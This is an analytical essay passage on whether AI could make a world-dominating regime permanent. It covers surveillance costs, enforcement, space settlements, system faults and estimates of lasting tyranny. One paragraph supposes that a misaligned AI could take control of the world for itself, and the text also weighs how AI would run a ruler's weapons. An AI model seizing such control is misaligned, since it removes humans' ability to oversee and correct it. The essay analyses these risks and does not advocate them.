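Even a perfectly preserved record can need interpretation. An instruction to protect democracy could survive unchanged for a thousand years and still be unclear in a society of digital minds. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes settling such questions by starting several fresh copies of the original mind, giving them the facts in different orders and comparing their judgements. An institution that still feared drift could ban some kinds of philosophical inquiry, or stop technological progress altogether so that fewer new questions arose.

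Such a ban would be much safer for an institution without rivals. Japan could do without guns only while it was isolated, and a world ruler that stopped all research would take the same risk if anyone outside its control continued.

Finnveden and his colleagues are confident that a dominant institution could store its goals and defend itself against outsiders, but they are less sure that it could align its AI and prevent drift. They know of no convincing objection to the possibility of complete stability, but can't rule out every source of drift. They think such an institution would face an easier alignment problem than today's companies do, because it could rely on AI of roughly human ability, ban anything more capable and spend years inspecting each system.

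That is plausible for an institution that has been secure for a long time. A leader that had just won a race might be in a much worse position, because it would depend on superintelligent systems it had built in a hurry. It would have to understand or replace those systems while they were running its army.

### Enforcing the rules

Constant surveillance would need a huge amount of hardware. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that in 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour. Assigning that much to each of 8 billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the world's annual output. If computing became 100 times cheaper, the cost would fall to $7 trillion, about 7% of today's output. The paper predicts that AI will make computing cheaper and the world much richer, and concludes that a dominant institution could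 therefore afford constant surveillance.

To stay dominant, an actor would mainly have to stop people from acquiring very powerful weapons, building a rival institution or escaping into space, and it probably wouldn't have to watch everyone closely to do this. It might also have to suppress a few ideas or technologies that could make its AI less reliable.

An actor might find a secret data centre by digital means, but would still have to send people or machines to shut it down. It would need drones, robots or police in every region, and factories to replace lost machines. It would also need to control the supply of advanced chips and electricity, so that nobody else could run a competing system on a large scale.

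Physical force would be just as limited without digital means. A ruler with a million armed robots would still need to know where to send them and be able to check that nobody had changed their orders.

New technology can help rebels too. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, points to the internet and encrypted messages as new tools against authority, though he sees a credible chance that the balance will shift towards control. Encryption can hide messages but not a missile factory, so it would be more useful to rebels whose weapon was software, which they could build with very little equipment.

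### Settlements in space

A space settlement that could make its own energy, chips and weapons could become a new rival. A ruler on Earth could send orders to a settlement inside the solar system within hours, and might threaten to cut off its essential supplies. Neither would work well with a self-sufficient settlement around another star.

Even the nearest star to the Sun is about 4.2 light years away. If a settlement there rebelled, the news would take more than four years to reach Earth. A force that left immediately and travelled at a tenth of the speed of light would take another 42 years to arrive, giving the rebels about 46 years to prepare.

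The ruler would therefore have to send the means of control with the settlers. Finnveden and his colleagues argue that each expedition could carry AI with the same preserved goals, along with rules fixed in advance for resolving differences when settlements met again. The AI would also need control of its settlement's weapons and factories, since it couldn't wait for help from home.

Expanding into space would make dominance harder to keep. If each of 100 settlements had an independent 0.01% chance of breaking away each year, the chance that none did so within a century would be about 37%. The ruler could avoid this risk by forbidding settlement, but it would then have to stop every unauthorised launch for as long as it ruled.

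### Faults, quarrels and blind spots

A fault shared by every copy of an AI system could make all the backups fail at once. Finnveden and his colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about attempts to overthrow a dominant institution, since one hack might do far more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one. The institution could use several designs so that no single flaw affected them all. But these systems might also interpret its goals differently, which could cause a split.

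The people in charge might quarrel before they had finished building such a system, because whoever could edit the stored goals would effectively control the future. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that people who disagree could design AI to enforce a compromise between them. That might prevent later conflicts, but only if they trusted one another, or the AI, enough to give up control at the same time.

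The AI could also take control for itself. Finnveden and his colleagues accept that if alignment isn't solved, misaligned AI would probably end up ruling the world. Such an AI would face its own problems of drift and conflict between copies. *AGI and Lock-in* doesn't examine how stable the AI's rule would be.

A central ruler may also make terrible decisions because it doesn't know enough. Officials who fear a dictator have good reason to hide bad news from him. Egorov and Sonin, in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, give Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait as examples of the disasters that dictatorships often bring on themselves. They blame both the leaders' miscalculations and the institutions around them.

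AI officials might report failures more honestly if their designers had rewarded honesty. They still couldn't report what nobody had measured or predict every effect of a decision. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies, which would let it compare different ways of doing things. A ruler afraid of dissent would have reason to suppress that variety.

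Economic mistakes alone might not end a dominant actor's rule, since it would have no competitors and an automated army wouldn't mutiny over food shortages. The actor's most dangerous mistakes would be about its own security, such as installing a flawed update to the AI that ran all its weapons.

### Decades or millions of years

It is much easier to explain how AI could help a regime last for decades than how it could make one permanent. Surveillance and loyal robot soldiers might protect a ruler for a lifetime, even one without a reliable successor. North Korea has lasted since 1948 without these advantages, so a regime that had them could plausibly last for decades, although North Korea has never had to control the whole world.

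Dominance could last indefinitely only if nearly everything in the lock-in argument worked, including faithful AI successors and control of distant settlements. No historical case tests this directly. *AGI and Lock-in* expresses the most confidence about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because such a civilisation could avoid new problems by stagnating. The paper also says it is more likely than not that lock-in could last even trillions of years, provided that no alien civilisation interferes.

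Natural disasters also matter over such long periods. Ord put the natural risk of human extinction or permanent collapse at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of such a disaster in a million years would be about 63%. AI might survive many disasters that would kill people, since it doesn't need crops and could run on nuclear power if dust blocked the Sun.

Estimates of the likelihood of lasting tyranny are little more than informed guesses. Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand, a figure he repeated on Econlib in 2008. He would raise this to 25% if the world ended up with only one country, and lower it to 0.1% if the number of countries didn't fall. His estimate therefore depends heavily on whether competition from other countries survives.

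80,000 Hours gives a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible over roughly the next century, a 25% chance that someone then tries to establish it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. The product is about 0.3%. Caplan's 5% is about 0.5% per century if spread evenly over ten centuries, so the two estimates are closer than they look. Neither estimate covers a democratic or otherwise benign singleton, which could also last.

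A regime could last without being nearly invulnerable from the start. Finnveden and his colleagues point out that it could first secure itself for a few decades and use that time to prepare for the next few centuries. If its yearly risk of collapse was 1% for the first 50 years and then halved every 50 years, it would have about a 37% chance of never collapsing, and its opponents would have their best opportunity in the first 50 years. But to have any chance of never collapsing, it would need the risk to keep falling forever. If the risk stopped falling at 0.01% a year, the regime would have only an even chance of lasting another 7,000 years.
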